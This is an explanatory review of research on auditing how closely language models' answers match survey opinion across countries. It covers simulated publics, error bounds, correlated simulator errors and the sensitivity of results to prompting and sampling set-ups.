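Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the idea to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to an Anthropic chat model and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people in each country who chose the options:

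similarity = average over questions of (1 − Jensen–Shannon distance)

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so a similarity of 1 means identical answers.

When Durmus and colleagues asked the questions as written, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions the model was much more one-sided than people. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

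In another experiment, the model was asked how someone from a named country would respond. Its answers generally moved towards that country's survey results, but they could overshoot. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% consider it acceptable. Without a named country, the model gave 0.8% for "unacceptable". When asked to answer as a Russian, it gave 73.9% for "unacceptable" and only 0.5% for "acceptable".

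Finally, they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish without naming a country, and the model's answers were still closest to those of the same Western countries. When the prompt asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model's answer was that the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest, the view of 57% of Turks, but when the prompt asked the question itself in Turkish, the answer favored free speech.

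Researchers can use GlobalOpinionQA to test a model's own views or, by naming a country in the prompt, to test how well the model simulates respondents from that country. A good score on one test doesn't imply a good score on the other. Durmus and colleagues don't claim that a model ought to match any country's views. One of their questions asks whether men make better business executives than women, and if a country's public says yes, a developer might reasonably want the model to disagree.

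### A newer audit of 66 countries

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, audited eight models against 66 countries and territories, using 144 World Values Survey questions. They had each model write out a percentage for every option. Their score also takes the order of the options into account:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − W / (N − 1))

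Here N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to match the real ones. Moving everyone from "agree strongly" to "agree" on a four-option scale would lower the score by a third of a point.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It also scored well for Mongolia and Slovakia, so the amount of text from a country doesn't fully determine how closely a model matches opinion there.

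A raw score is hard to interpret because some countries are closer to world opinion than others. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the average of all the countries' answers against each country. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to American opinion as this average was, and closer than the average to opinion in some other rich countries. It was further than the average from opinion in most countries, including Chile, where its raw score looked excellent.

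Unlike Durmus and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language usually helped, raising the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. With no country named, switching from English to Chinese raised DeepSeek-R1's score for China from 0.817 to 0.850. Liu and colleagues used newer models and collected answers differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. None of their eight languages is African, though some are European languages that some Africans speak.

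In the countries selected as well matched, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave answers closer to surveys from 2017 to 2022 than to surveys from 2005 to 2014. An auditor whose only survey of a country dates from 2006 might therefore mistake changes in public opinion for a fault in the model.

A model that writes "70% agree" in an audit may be estimating what people think instead of expressing a view. Jang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o suggest that a model could earn a high alignment score while giving every user the same answer. To find out what users see, an auditor should ask the question in many separate conversations and count how often each answer appears.

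### When the auditor simulates the public

In a data-poor country, the auditor has no real answers to compare with the model's and might simulate them. The audit then reports the gap between the model and the simulated public, which can differ from the true gap by as much as the simulation's error. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

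reported gap − simulation error ≤ true gap ≤ reported gap + simulation error

Suppose 20% of the public holds a view, the simulation estimates 50%, and a model endorses the view 70% of the time. The audit would report a gap of 20 points when the true gap is 50. The table also gives these gaps on the Jensen–Shannon measures, using base-2 logarithms.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Jensen–Shannon distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
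|---|---|---|---|
| Model and simulated public (reported gap) | 20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Simulated and real public (simulation error) | 30 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Model and real public (true gap) | 50 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

When gaps are measured in points or as distances, the true gap is at most the reported gap plus the simulation error. This limit doesn't hold for divergences, since the true gap here is 0.19, much more than 0.03 plus 0.07. An auditor who wants to know how wrong the result could be therefore needs to take the square root of each divergence before adding them.

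An audit can also report a gap of the right size in the wrong direction. If 20% of the real public and 50% of the simulated public hold a view that the model endorses 35% of the time, the model is 15 points above the real public, but the audit reports it as 15 points below. A developer who trained the model to close the reported gap would double the real gap to 30 points.

Simulation can also make a model look worse. On the question about unmarried adults, the Anthropic model's own answers were about 30 points below the real Russian figure for "unacceptable". The gap would have been 73 points if measured against the same model's simulated Russians.

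Liu and colleagues' scores show how much this uncertainty matters for a whole questionnaire. GPT-5's own answers in English scored 0.835 for China. When the researchers told it to answer as a Chinese person, it scored 0.895, an error of 0.105 from a perfect score of 1. If an auditor used those simulated answers in place of the survey, GPT-5's own score could fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.94. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt were only 0.11 apart. The error would probably be larger for a country with less text online than China.

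An auditor who knows the size of the simulation's error can allow for it. Suppose a model passes if it is within 20 points of the public, and the simulation is off by no more than ten. The model then definitely passes if the gap between it and the simulated public is ten points or less, and definitely fails if the gap is more than 30. For anything in between, the auditor needs interviews, which could also be used for rectification. If nobody has surveyed the country, the auditor can't put a limit on the error, so no simulated gap can show whether the model passes.

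### When both models make the same mistake

The worst case for an audit is one in which the simulator and the audited model are wrong in the same way. Suppose the audited model's answers are typically 25 points from the public's, the simulation is typically off by 15, and neither leans in one direction on average. The reported gap depends on the correlation (ρ) between their errors across questions:

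reported gap² = 25² + 15² − 2ρ × 25 × 15

If the errors are uncorrelated, the audit measures a typical gap of about 29 points, slightly more than the true 25. With a correlation of 0.5, it measures 22 points, and with a correlation of 0.8, 16. Any correlation above 0.3 makes the model look closer to the public than it is.

Related models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text and then go through similar training. In the extreme case, a developer audits a model against respondents simulated by that same model. A model that always favoured freedom over security would perfectly match the Jordanians that Qwen2.5-72B simulated in English, although most real Jordanians chose security.

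A simulator from another company, or even another country, may still share the audited model's errors. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's pattern of scores across countries resembled those of other models, such as GPT-4, and that it wasn't especially close to Chinese opinion. But errors don't always match. In the Russian example, the model's own answers were too permissive, while its simulated Russians were too strict.

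In countries that have surveys, auditors can compare the two models' errors question by question to measure how correlated they are. Elsewhere, they can run several unrelated simulators. If the results disagree, at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the simulators may have learned the same mistake.

### How training changes the simulator

Most auditors would use a commercial chat model as the simulator because that is what companies sell. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested this choice by comparing three base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further into assistants. The comparison used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans.

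Each model did two tasks. In the first, it played individual respondents in an interview, and another model sorted its free-text replies into the survey's answer options. In the second, it directly predicted the percentage of respondents who would choose each option. The table shows the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real results, averaged over the whole public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

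| Model | Playing respondents, base | Playing respondents, assistant | Predicting percentages, base | Predicting percentages, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

The assistants were much worse at playing respondents. Their error was higher than the 27.1% produced by giving every option an equal share. Their replies were also far more alike than those of the base models, and raising the temperature didn't fix this. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant asked to play a Republican is a character playing another character, which narrows the range of what it says. They also note a simpler explanation, that the extra training makes all of a model's output less varied.

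The base models weren't good at the task either. By this measure they were about as accurate as guessing equal shares, though they clearly beat that guess on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them. An audit using the assistants' simulated groups could therefore make a model look much closer to one group than to another when the real difference is small.

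The assistants predicted percentages more accurately in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger assistant tested only on this task, had an error of 14.2%. So an auditor who needs only national percentages should ask an assistant for them directly, and one who needs realistic interview replies should try a base model.

An error of 14.2% is still large for an audit, and it comes from a country that models have unusually good information about. Developers of the leading models don't release their base versions, so Grief-Albert and colleagues couldn't check whether the same pattern holds for them.

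### Auditing the simulator first

The natural remedy is to test the simulator before using it in an audit. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a standard procedure for this. A model receives a group's demographic profile and the group's real answers to some questions. It then predicts the percentage of the group that will choose each answer to a different question, and the evaluators compare its prediction with the group's actual answers.

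In the project's example, the model is told that 70% of young urban women in the United States find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and that 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. It must then predict the group's views on emotional bonds with AI chatbots. The real answers come from the Global Dialogues, which cover opinions about AI. The test can also check whether a model predicts regional differences. Agnew reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions tended to reject the idea that AI might be conscious, while Southern Europeans were more open to it.

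The framework is meant to measure whether a model is accurate, adjusts its predictions when given more information about a group, and performs equally well for different populations. Scores by region would be the most useful result for anyone auditing models in data-poor countries. The project has promised a leaderboard, but its introduction gives no scores, and Agnew says the work is at an early stage. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that the project had released the framework in a series of posts rather than in a technical paper. Evan Hadfield, who leads the work, presented it to opinion researchers in February 2026, according to WAPOR's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*.

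Results for single countries would be hard to interpret because a round of the Global Dialogues has only about 17 participants per country on average. If opinion in a country is evenly divided, a random sample of 17 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Even a simulator that gave the true figure would appear to be off by about ten points on average. Pooling countries into regions reduces this noise but hides differences within each region. A high score would show only that a model can predict the views of people who join online panels.

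A good score could also come mostly from the answers supplied in the prompt. A model might do well by assuming that people who accept bonds with pets will accept bonds with chatbots, without knowing anything about the country. The evaluators could measure this effect by running the test with and without those answers. They could also compare each model with a simple rule, such as predicting that every group will answer as the participants did overall.

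Auditors can't use the framework in places where no one has done interviews, because they have no earlier answers to put in the prompt and no real answers to score the prediction against.

eWEEK also points out that institutions have no shared standard for deciding when a simulation is representative enough. For an audit, the standard depends on the gap the auditor needs to detect. A simulator with an error of ten points could expose a model that is 50 points from the public, but it can't certify that a model is within five.

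### Views that don't go together

Most audits score each question separately and average the results, so they don't measure which views the same people hold together. Suppose half of a country wants chatbots to defer to parents, and the same half wants them to defer to religious teaching. A simulation might get both percentages right but assign the two views to different halves of the population. A model that always defers to parents and never to religion would get the same score against the real and simulated publics, even though half the simulated public holds that combination of views and nobody in the real country does.

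In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulations reproduce these relations. They used 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They had Phi-3, a small model, answer as each group, either by prompting it to or by using OpinionGPT, a version trained on Reddit posts associated with that group.

The researchers calculated how strongly the groups' average answers rose and fell together for each pair of questions, using most of the questions. They then compared the simulated pattern of correlations with the real one. The patterns from two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of 0.999, while the simulated and real patterns had a correlation of only 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.09 for OpinionGPT.

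OpinionGPT generally came closer to the real answer shares, so an auditor who looked only at shares would have picked the simulator with the worse pattern. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT's correlation fell to about zero, while the prompted model's rose to 0.24. These results show that accurate shares don't guarantee an accurate pattern, but they come from one small model, and ten overlapping groups can't show how individuals' views go together within a single country.

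### Results that depend on the set-up

The audited model's own answers can be as unstable as the simulated public's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey. He varied whether the models explained their reasoning before answering, and whether they always chose the most likely next word or drew words at random in proportion to their probability.

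With reasoning and random sampling, the French model Mistral's answers differed from Americans' by about 15% of the answer scale (the square root of Libovický's reported figure of 0.022). The difference rose to about 43% when the model used the most likely word instead of sampling. By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by about 9%, and Germans and Iranians by about 26%. The set-up therefore determined whether Mistral appeared closer to Americans than Germans are to Iranians, or much further away.

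The choice of measure also changed the results. Across models, countries and languages, the correlation between two common measures of error was only 0.465. The set-up in which Mistral best matched average answers also produced unrealistic correlations between answers. On a measure of how much these correlations differ between populations, it was 1.62 from Americans, while pairs of real countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart.

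Liu and colleagues' results were more reassuring. When they shuffled the answer options or changed the examples in the prompt, each model's scores across countries correlated at 0.96 or higher with the original scores. But these changes were milder than Libovický's, and a high correlation means only that the pattern across countries stayed much the same. The scores could still have all risen or fallen together, which would matter to an auditor with a fixed pass mark.

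Libovický recommends letting models reason before answering, collecting dozens of random answers and reporting several measures. An audit against a simulated public needs these precautions for both the audited model and the simulator, because the auditor has to choose a set-up for each. With five options for each, there are 25 possible audits of the same model, and a company that wanted a pass could run them all and publish the most favourable result. Outsiders could trust the result more if the auditor published both set-ups and the pass mark before running the test.
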